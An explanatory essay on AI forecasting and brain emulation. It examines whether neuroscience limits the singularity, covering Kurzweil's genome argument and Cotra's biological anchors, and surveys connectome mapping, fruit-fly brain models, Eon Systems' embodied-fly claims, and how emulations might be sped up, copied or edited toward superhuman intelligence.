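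In the passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves say that brain science must accelerate massively if the singularity is to happen on anything like Kurzweil's timeline. They do not say that a singularity is impossible without neuroscience. The outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* gives three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. They suppose that the singularity might happen one day, but think it is a very long way off. Chalmers, who allows centuries for human-level AI, could accept nearly all of this.

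Allen and Greaves also discussed building AI from scratch, but the complexity brake is a weak argument against it. The brake is the difficulty of understanding brains, which may not affect engineers who are not studying them. Against this route, Allen and Greaves argued instead that the AI programs of the day were brittle, with deep knowledge of narrow subjects but without the general knowledge that a child picks up early. In an online discussion of the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one commenter thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence. Allen had given an example of an inference that programs could not make, that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that by the time AI could infer that, strong AI would not be far off. Any current chatbot can make the inference, so the brittleness argument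 seems dated, but this does not show that the commenter was right about how near strong AI would then be.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen cited only a 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He also clarified that he wanted to learn how the types of neuron and the functional modules work and use the brain's methods to guide the design of intelligent systems, not simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what its parts do. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. So by his own account, knowledge of the brain speeds up the work, but the work would not obviously stop without it.

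His answer to the complexity brake is an argument about information. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which is two bits, so the whole genome comes to

3.2 billion × 2 bits = 6.4 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes

Kurzweil estimated that the genome, much of which is repetitive, could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, of which about 25 million concern the brain. Specifying a separate design for every circuit in the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so the brain must consist largely of patterns that repeat with variations, and learning supplies the rest. Engineers already write programs of more than 25 million bytes.

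The calculation does limit how much *inherited* design there can be, but it is much less useful for predicting how long scientists will take to work that design out. The biologist P. Z. Myers had objected to an earlier version, arguing that the genome does not contain a description of a brain. It takes part in a long process of development, in which proteins fold, cells signal to one another and neurons respond to their surroundings. Someone who had only the genome would have to work out that whole process before knowing what it builds. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a single page, but people have been working out their consequences for more than two thousand years. Allen and Greaves could therefore accept Kurzweil's estimate in full and still expect neuroscientists to take a century to work out the brain's design.

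This objection doesn't defeat Kurzweil's smaller claim, however, which requires only some useful methods from the brain rather than its whole design. Researchers can learn that the visual system processes a picture in stages without deriving the brain's design from the genome. But the smaller claim makes his date harder to defend. Researchers can at least try to extrapolate when they will have mapped a whole brain, but they have no trend from which to extrapolate when they will have borrowed enough good ideas from it.

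### Copying without understanding

Some people think Allen is wrong to require understanding at all. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, points out that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Someone can copy an encrypted disk without being able to read it, and perhaps a brain could be copied without understanding the neural code.

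The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the strongest demand for understanding in the 2012 symposium. He held that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered that brute-force physical emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, and that the theory could come later because an emulation is much easier to experiment on than a living brain. He added that artificial evolution and machine learning might take a route quite unlike that of human intelligence, which would also make complete self-knowledge unnecessary.

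An essay in The New Atlantis takes the opposite view, arguing that if the mind is a program, nobody can emulate it without first knowing which program it is and which physical structure in the brain runs it. Similarly, someone copying the disk has to know that the information is in the magnetisation and not in the scratches on the case, because even a very precise copy of the scratches would not reproduce the information.

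Cannon and the essay are both partly right, because computing power can make up for ignorance about the brain. A team that knew exactly which features of a neuron matter could simulate only those. A team that didn't know would have to include the cell's chemistry in case it mattered, and a team that knew nothing would have to simulate every molecule, which it might never have enough computing power to do. So copying a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but in practice it requires considerable knowledge of neurons. This partly supports Allen and Greaves, since the variety of neurons that slows down work on a theory would also slow down work on a copy.

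### Prinz's dilemma

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) argues that Chalmers's reasoning proves both too much and too little, and that if it were right, the singularity would already exist. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the symposium, summarizes Prinz's position as a dilemma: either we are already uploads and the singularity is here, or we are not uploads and it will never happen.

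The dilemma draws on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably run many simulated worlds, and simulated people will greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Anyone who thinks a singularity is likely should therefore suspect that they are simulated. Prinz adds that the beings running our simulation would probably destroy us before we could build an AI++ that threatened them.

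Chalmers treats emulation as evidence that human-level AI is possible, not as a condition for reaching it. Because the dilemma is about uploads, readers may think his first premise rests on emulation. That reading fits his 2012 reply better than the 2010 article, which it fits poorly because he also argued from evolution there. The dilemma doesn't depend on emulation being necessary for a singularity either. It does require that someone can create simulated people, but the superintelligent beings could do that *after* their own singularity, however they reached it.

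Chalmers answers Prinz without discussing emulation. He is fairly sympathetic to the simulation argument but expects that most simulations would go unobserved. Superintelligent beings might leave millions running overnight and look only at the statistics in the morning. A simulated AI++ could do little harm to makers who never observe it, so they would have little reason to shut its world down. If they did, the shutdown would count as a defeater, which his conclusion already allows for.

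### The hidden premise and the aeroplane

A critic who argues that there will be no intelligence explosion because neuroscience is slow must also assume that only a brain-like system can be generally intelligent, and that people can build one only through neuroscience. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because a learning process might produce something brain-like even if nobody involved had studied a brain, much as octopuses and humans independently evolved similar eyes.

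Landgrebe and Smith come closest to stating the premise, but their use of "emulation" makes it hard to assess. As Rapaport shows in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they define an emulation as one thing's imitation of another's behaviour. On that definition, human-level AI almost trivially requires emulation, since a machine with human abilities would have to behave in many ways as humans do, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to model the brain. If "emulation" instead means reproducing the brain's inner workings, engineers would have to model the brain, but the claim that human-level AI requires emulation then needs a separate argument. Rapaport also asks whose brain they would have to reproduce, since there is no generic one. Human intelligence covers a range, and he credits his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro with the point that a machine only has to fall somewhere within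 it.

The usual reply to the assumption that the brain must be understood or copied first is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make this comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They say that people succeeded at flight when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that could pass for pigeons.

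Studying birds did help the Wright brothers build an aeroplane, although nobody had to explain how feathers work first. Wilbur watched buzzards and concluded that they keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a wing that twisted.

The analogy is good enough to refute the idea that matching a natural ability *always* requires copying the natural mechanism. It supports nothing stronger, for several reasons. The Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel, and this told them which features of a bird they could do without. Nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence, so nobody can say with much confidence which features of the brain are the feathers. Allen and Greaves could fairly say that this theory is exactly what is missing. (A defender of machine learning could answer that training finds out by trial and error what works.)

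The analogy with flight also relies on hindsight. In 1890, people could only have hoped that aeroplanes would work, and the analogy can't show that any particular design for a thinking machine will work.

Aeroplanes fly faster than birds and carry more, but they cannot land on a twig, find their own food or lay eggs. An AI might likewise outdo people at many tasks and still be unable to do others. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines has to produce the next, so the important ability is the equivalent of laying eggs. An AI could start an explosion while lacking many other human abilities, but not without this one, however well it did everything else.

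### Four uses of the brain in a forecast

Much of the confusion comes from the fact that forecasters use the brain for several purposes, often in the same book. There are at least four:

- as a thing to copy, where the machine is an emulation of a brain;
- as a source of design ideas, where engineers borrow some of its methods;
- as proof that a physical object can be intelligent;
- as a yardstick for how much computing power intelligence needs.

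Brain emulation is necessary only for outcomes that involve copying a brain. Forecasts that people will upload their minds, or that the first human-level AI will be a scanned brain running on a computer, will be wrong if nobody can emulate a brain.

Design ideas can come from very incomplete knowledge of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a much simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, and artificial neural networks descend from it. Neuroscientists have since found that real neurons are far more complicated, but the networks still work. The complexity brake might reduce the supply of new ideas of this sort, but engineers would keep the ones they already have, and how many more they need is a question about AI rather than the brain.

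A living brain is enough to show that matter can be intelligent, whether or not anyone ever scans one. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a conference account, treats Kurzweil's analysis of the brain as in some sense an existence proof for AI. It contrasts this with the "synthetic" approach of building AI directly, which had no existence proof, although two of its advocates thought it could beat Kurzweil's date of 2029 with enough resources. The contrast is fair, because a brain cannot show that a quite different design will also work.

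### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters have most often used the brain as a yardstick, which requires an estimate of its computing power. Bostrom and Vinge estimated the power needed to *run* a machine as capable as a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a much more elaborate draft report on how much computation it would take to *train* such a machine, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

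Cotra used several "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology that might indicate the size of the task. One is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10^15 operations per second, over about 30 years (10^9 seconds), this gives

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

The other extreme is all the computation done by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, which she put at roughly 10^41 operations. Between the extremes, she considered a neural network that takes about as much computing power to run as a brain and is trained with current machine learning methods. The computation needed to train it depends on how many examples it needs and how long it must run on each before its performance can be measured, which could be from seconds to years. Another anchor bases the number of adjustable values in the network on the size of the genome. She weighted these possibilities,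 made assumptions about cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

All of this assumes that the brain's resources indicate something about what a machine will need, though it doesn't involve scanning a brain or knowing how one works. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use power quite differently from brains, and he thought they would use computation differently too.

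This is a strong objection to taking any single anchor as an estimate. The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, which suggests that biology does not settle the matter. Later experience also supports the objection. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is some twenty times the computation of a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 clearly fell short of an educated adult at some tasks. Cotra had given the upbringing anchor little weight, partly because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought training with quick feedback was more likely to be enough, and partly because she had come to picture a lower bar, an AI able to automate AI research.

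Chalmers thought in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms, rather than computing power. Nobody had come close to finding them, in his view, so extrapolating hardware was a poor guide to AI progress. Cotra answers that algorithms and computing power can substitute for each other to some extent. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and with enough computation a crude learning method may find what nobody knew how to program. Her model assumes that algorithms improve steadily, but the rate is another guess.

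Most of Cotra's anchors start from an estimate of the brain's computing speed, so her figures would change if neuroscientists found that single neurons compute far more than she assumed, even if nobody had ever tried to emulate a brain. If emulation failed only because no scanner was good enough, that would not affect her figures.

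## What brain emulation requires and how far it has got

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists published a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system (a connectome) in 1986, so emulation evidently requires more than a wiring diagram. Researchers also have to record the brain's activity, build a model from the activity and the wiring, give the model a body, and check it against the living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

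### Recording the activity

Researchers record a brain's activity before mapping its structure, because the mapping destroys the brain. They can insert electrodes that pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons. They can also engineer animals whose neurons glow when active and film the neurons through a microscope. They use some of the recordings to set the model's parameters and the rest to test its predictions.

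Every method of recording brain activity is limited in coverage, speed or duration. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record from a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging, the main filming method, has covered about a million neurons in the mouse cortex and about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain, but it often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to separate individual spikes. Voltage imaging is fast enough and has recently approached tens of thousands of neurons, though only for short periods. Nobody has recorded even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals because of physical limits on recording from living tissue.

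Even a complete recording of neural activity might not determine an emulation's parameters. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out which, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching on one neuron with light (optogenetics) and watching the others.

### Mapping the structure

To map the wiring, technicians chemically fix the dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, which lists the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

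Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. Even at $100, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also large and have complex branches, which makes them harder to proofread. Scientists have finished connectomes of the adult fruit fly, but the largest pieces of mouse and human brain they have reconstructed in this detail are about a cubic millimetre. As of the 2025 report, people had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece.

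In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would take. According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 Asimov Press essay by a co-author of the 2025 report, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. The essay's own estimate is about five years and $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron.

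Most of the saving has to come from proofreading. The essay credits three advances:

- expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue to twenty times its size so that researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes;
- protein barcodes from the non-profit E11 Bio, which give each neuron a distinct colour and make it easier to tell which fragments belong to the same cell;
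- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

At that last rate, proofreading a mouse brain, which is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, would take more than seven million hours. The $100 million budget might cover this if the hours are computer time, but if each hour needs a person, it leaves less than $14 an hour for everything, including microscopes. The estimate is plausible only if the barcodes and better software remove most of the human work, and nobody has yet shown this on a whole mouse brain.

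Even if connectomes became cheap, they would still lack information that an emulation needs. Electron microscopes show where a synapse is but reveal little about its receptors or the ion channels in the neurons on either side, both of which affect how strongly one neuron influences another. Expansion microscopy may also help with this, because it can preserve labels on particular proteins.

Dead tissue can be preserved, so a team can take as long as it needs to scan it. Researchers will therefore probably map a whole mouse brain long before they can record activity across one. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn how function follows from structure in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can hope to measure both. They would then infer the function of mammalian neurons from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

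### Running the model

A modeller has to choose equations for the neurons. A common choice, and one of the simplest, is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage *v* follows

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

Here *g* is the recent input from other neurons, *V*rest is the resting voltage, and *T* sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and represent its ion channels.

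Computers are already fast enough to simulate a mouse brain using simple models of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this requires around 10^14 operations per second, which a single top graphics chip can supply. But it also requires 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip they cite has 288 gigabytes. The simulation therefore has to run on several chips and send spikes between them over comparatively slow links. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore name memory and interconnect (the links between chips), rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks.

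Researchers have already run larger simulations. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. According to Asimov Press, the model simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which must have taken about ten hours. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the model was not a copy of that brain.

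*Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports on a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. The review argues that a brain model's fidelity depends on how much scientists can measure, and that the number of neurons a computer can simulate is a poor guide to it.

The best-known brain model based on real wiring is of the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues connected about 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons according to the fly connectome. They weighted each connection by its number of synapses and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only biophysical parameter they adjusted was the strength per synapse; they took the rest from earlier work. When they activated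 the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis to feed.

Of the 164 predictions that the team could test in living flies, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 106 of the predictions appear to come from one experiment, in which the team used light to switch on one type of neuron at a time and watched for the proboscis to extend. The model predicted an extension for 11 types, and 10 of them produced one. It predicted none for the other 95, but 4 of those produced one anyway. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But because only 14 types produced an extension, predicting no extension every time would have scored 87 per cent. On the remaining 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

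Shuffling the connection strengths gave better evidence that the wiring matters. Activating the sugar neurons at a moderate rate made the proboscis neuron fire in every run with the real connections, but in only 1 of 100 runs with the shuffled ones. The model is good at predicting which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but Shiu and colleagues do not expect its firing rates to be accurate, and they did not test whether it could control a whole fly.

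### Giving the model a body

A brain model needs a body because an animal's movements change what it senses next. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video showing a virtual fly alongside a display of its simulated brain. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly".

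Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds simulated taste and touch into the brain model and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It converts that activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate a fly's movements, then move the legs. The team chose some of the conversions by hand. The visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative", with little effect on what the fly did.

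Eon showed that a brain model built from a connectome can select among ready-made behaviours in a closed loop. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique, calls this useful engineering but points out that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon also simulated none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turn the brain's commands into leg movements.

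Several independent neuroscientists interviewed for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) were unconvinced. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said that Eon had "under-delivered" and should have compared the virtual fly with real data. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal thought the company's explanation was not enough to validate its claims. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the model was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because it lacked details such as transmitters and connection strengths. This last criticism is a little too harsh, since the model does include predicted transmitters and uses synapse counts in place of connection strengths, although neither the transmitters nor the strengths were measured directly.

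Even an adviser to Eon, Brain Preservation Foundation president Kenneth Hayworth, objected. He wrote that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy", which neither he nor Eon's post explained. The number matches the share of Shiu's predictions that agreed with experiments. If that is where it came from, it measures the accuracy of the older brain model, not of the embodied fly's behavior. Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put the criticisms to him, but said that there are different levels of upload and that this one was not a perfect replica.

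In a post quoted by Futurism, Eon's other cofounder, Alex Wissner-Gross, wrote that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Asimov Press's optimistic estimate allows more than twice as long for the wiring diagram alone.

### Checking it against the animal

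It is hard to tell whether a model that behaves correctly does so for the right reasons. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. They then trained artificial neural networks to carry signals into and out of the worm model until the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, but the added networks could generate the walking themselves. Eon had not used this kind of training, but the experiment shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation.

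One of the paper's peer reviewers wondered whether the worm's wiring had helped after all, since crawling and walking are both rhythmic. Another said the researchers should repeat the experiment with the worm's connections shuffled. If a shuffled network did just as well, the wiring would be irrelevant.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran this kind of test on a virtual fly in October. They used a newer connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, and did no training. The fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources in arenas full of obstacles, but only 18 per cent when they shuffled which neurons connected to which. They concluded that the fly needed the measured wiring to navigate.

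A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt their system in *The cyborg fly* and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule. The network supplied only the odour's valence, a single number indicating whether the fly should approach or avoid it. Shuffling the wiring presumably spoiled this number and left the rule without a useful input. The wiring therefore mattered, but the hand-written rule, rather than the simulated brain, steered the fly round walls to the odour.

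Muñoz Arias also ran two fly connectomes of the brain and nerve cord, one female and one male, in simulated bodies. Without engineered help, the fly extended its proboscis in response to sugar, and its leg pushed back when something moved it. In the male, an object looming on one side also excited escape neurons on that side. But neither model could hold its body upright, walk on six legs or stabilise itself in flight. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for these abilities, and the simulated neurons could only steer those controllers.

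The field still has no standard test of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want one that covers embodied behaviour and responses to interference as well as neural activity. After the Eon video, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and ways to validate claims.

### How much detail is enough

Nobody knows how much of a brain's biology a model has to include. A connectome might be nearly enough, or an emulation might also need each cell's type and ion channels, the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, or even the states of individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least a verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond).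 No existing model has all of these.

The fly models' errors show which omissions matter. In Shiu's model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron, which quiets others, can have no effect on its own. The model therefore failed to predict that activating Phantom, a type of inhibitory neuron, makes a fly extend its proboscis. It also missed the role of Usnea, another type of neuron, which seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

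In Minnick's model, the escape signal at first failed to reach the motor neuron for jumping, because the connectome lists only 13 synapses between that neuron and the one carrying the signal. Real flies also have an electrical connection there, which the connectome omits, and the signal got through once the team added one by hand. A smell also activated 68 per cent of the neurons that encode odours for learning, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, until the team weakened one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. It is encouraging that a single adjustment made up for whatever biology was missing, but the team knew what to aim for only because other scientists had recorded from those neurons in living flies. For most of a mammal's brain, there may be no such recordings.

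In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that large brains should tolerate crude models, since neurons are noisy and each one matters less when there are many. Another replied that although random errors may cancel out, systematic ones do not. A tiny dose of LSD changes how the whole brain behaves because it alters the same kind of signalling everywhere, and a model missing one important receptor would also be wrong everywhere. The first reader answered that an error this large should show up in a small cluster of neurons in a dish, where researchers could find and correct it. That seems right for effects as strong as LSD's, but a subtle error might become visible only in a whole brain, over days of learning.

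### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model fitted to measurements of a particular person or thing. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes how an international team built twins of 6,986 people from functional MRI scans. Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions, and the team adjusted its parameters until its simulated scan resembled the person's real one. In a test on about 2,000 people, the twins fitted the recordings 12 per cent better on average than models of group averages did.

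Such a twin is a simulation in the strict sense. Each of its regions represents nearly a billion neurons, so it has no place to store a particular memory. MRI also measures neural activity only indirectly, and many different model settings could produce the same scan. Researchers might still use twins to study how the balance of excitation and inhibition differs between patients with dementia. Scanning more people would not turn the twins into emulations, because MRI cannot resolve individual neurons.

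### Dates, and help from AI

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 framework for emulation, published a Monte Carlo model in 2014 to estimate when emulation will first be available. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his median estimate as 2064. He drew random values for uncertain quantities, such as how much computing power an emulation needs and how quickly computers improve, and repeated this many times to get a spread of arrival dates. The spread shows how uncertain the answer is, but the dates are only as reliable as the ranges he chose, which he set before anyone had mapped an adult fly's brain. The Asimov Press essay also forecasts a human emulation within the next few decades.

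AI has already sped up part of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods for tracing neurons have cut important error rates at least tenfold, and that AI-based compression can shrink the image files by a factor of up to 128. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) mentions that Google helped with the tracing for the male fly connectome, and explains that the popular videos of that fly playing computer games are not uploads.

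Most researchers seem to expect human-level AI to arrive before emulation, according to AISafety.info. One reason is that AI engineers can use a partial understanding of the brain. Robin Hanson, however, still expected in 2024 that emulated people would arrive before other forms of cheap human-level AI.

If AI comes first, it could help complete a brain emulation, but it would help with some steps more than others. Tracing neurons and fitting models are mostly computation, which better software can speed up directly. Recording spikes from deep inside a living brain also requires new instruments and many animal experiments, which would take time even if an AI designed them.

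## Whether emulated brains could lead beyond human intelligence

If neuroscientists overcame these difficulties and ran a faithful emulation of an ordinary person, they would have human-level AI. According to Chalmers's extension premise, AI+ (a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human) should then follow within decades, absent defeaters. Emulation supports this premise much less strongly than the first, because a perfect copy of a person is only as intelligent as that person.

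### Extendible methods

Chalmers begins with the fact that computing products go out of date within a few years because somebody builds better ones, and he expects the same to happen with human-level AI. His argument relies on the idea of an extendible method. A method of producing intelligence is extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. The argument has three steps and a conclusion.

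- If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
- If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
- Extending the method will yield AI+.
- So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.

Chalmers thinks most of this follows from the definition of an extendible method, so that only the claim that such a method will produce AI needs defending. This reasoning has a small gap. AI may be no more intelligent than an average person, while AI+ must surpass everyone, so the method has to stay easy to improve across the whole upper half of human ability.

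Not every method of producing human-level intelligence can be extended to produce greater intelligence. The standard method is biological reproduction, and Chalmers points out that better sex would not give people more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering might change this. A summary of the argument on the discussion site LessWrong goes too far in saying that reproduction yields only human-level intelligence, because reproduction combined with natural selection turned small-brained apes into people. The main problem is that this takes millions of years.

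Engineers improve an emulation by making it more like the original brain. At first this may well make it more intelligent, since a crude emulation might be confused or forgetful, and fixing those errors would bring it closer to the person. Once it matches the person, greater accuracy won't make it more intelligent, because an accurate copy also reproduces the person's limitations.

According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers said in a talk at the Singularity Summit that neither reproduction nor emulation is an extendible method. In his article, he says only that they are "not obviously" extendible, but he still concludes that emulation alone will not be enough for AI+.

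Chalmers repairs the argument by weakening its first step, so that AI can come from a method that isn't extendible as long as that method soon leads to one that is. He finds this plausible for emulation, partly because he thinks that if AI is possible, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. Emulations could then help people find that process. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon similarly called emulation "not a stable resting point". On this view, emulations are useful as researchers and experimental subjects, and the more intelligent system may not otherwise depend on them.

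### Thinking faster

An emulation could run faster than the brain it came from if the hardware allowed. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of thought would take

8,760 hours / 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours

An emulated brain running at 1,000 times human speed would complete a forty-year career in about two weeks. Nobody is close to achieving this. The human-sized simulation at Fudan University ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so a similar model would have to run 120,000 times faster than that simulation did.

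In the Future Thinkers interview *Robin Hanson*, Hanson, who has written extensively about a society of emulations, gave an economic reason for emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed. He expected their economy to double every month, and emulations would want to finish a career before their jobs changed beyond recognition. Fitting a century of work into a month requires a speed-up of 1,200. He thought emulations could probably run at up to a million times human speed, but running twice as fast would cost about twice as much in hardware and energy. An employer could therefore have one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand at normal speed for about the same money. The fast one would be better for a long proof in which each step depends on the last, and the thousand for work they could divide.

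Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or concrete set any faster. To an emulation at this speed, a week-long experiment in a dish would seem to last 19 years. AI research has the same difficulty, because speeding up the emulation doesn't speed up the computers that run its experiments. If training a new AI system takes a month, the wait will feel like 83 years to the emulation that designed it. Suppose that a project takes a person ten months, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. The emulation needs about six and a half hours for the thinking but still a month for the experiments, so it finishes only about ten times as fast. It could run experiments in parallel or plan them better, but each one would still take just as long.

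Chalmers stipulates that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so a fast emulation of an average person isn't AI+. A century of study could still give it knowledge that no human acquires in a lifetime, if an emulated brain can keep learning that long.

### Copying the best workers

Copying is probably more important economically. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson supposed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer would train a few emulations intensively and copy the best, so a hospital that needed ten thousand surgeons could have ten thousand copies of its best one.

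The economist Arnold Kling (2008) doubted that brain emulation would work, because a brain depends on the experience of its body. He didn't see how an emulator could direct his body to catch a baseball without having lived in that body while he learned. But the emulation would be a copy of a brain that had lived in that body, so it would include whatever practice had changed in the brain, provided the scan captured it. This is why copying saves so much training.

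Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, added that employers could regularly save an emulation's state, find the point when it was most alert, and start a fresh copy from that point for each short task. They would delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman estimated that this might multiply productivity several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. He also recognised that it would be a one-off gain, because the method could not further improve workers who were already at their best.

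Copying the best emulated worker raises the average worker to that level, but no higher. Even a million copies of the most intelligent person alive would not include an AI+, which has to be more intelligent than that person.

### Editing the copy

Surpassing the best human requires changing the emulation. Shulman suggested altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expected most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but an occasional one to make it more productive. Researchers could also give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, test them all, and start the next generation from the best.

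This is selective breeding with a very short generation time, and it comes closest to making emulation itself an extendible method. The gains could accumulate, unlike the gain from copying people on a good day, but it is less clear that they would be gains in intelligence. Shulman wrote of improving "human capital", which includes skill and knowledge, and a better education might produce an excellent accountant who was no better at designing minds. The procedure also depends on deleting the unsuccessful emulations. If emulations are conscious, that may be a decisive reason not to use it, and refusing to do so would be what Chalmers calls a defeater.

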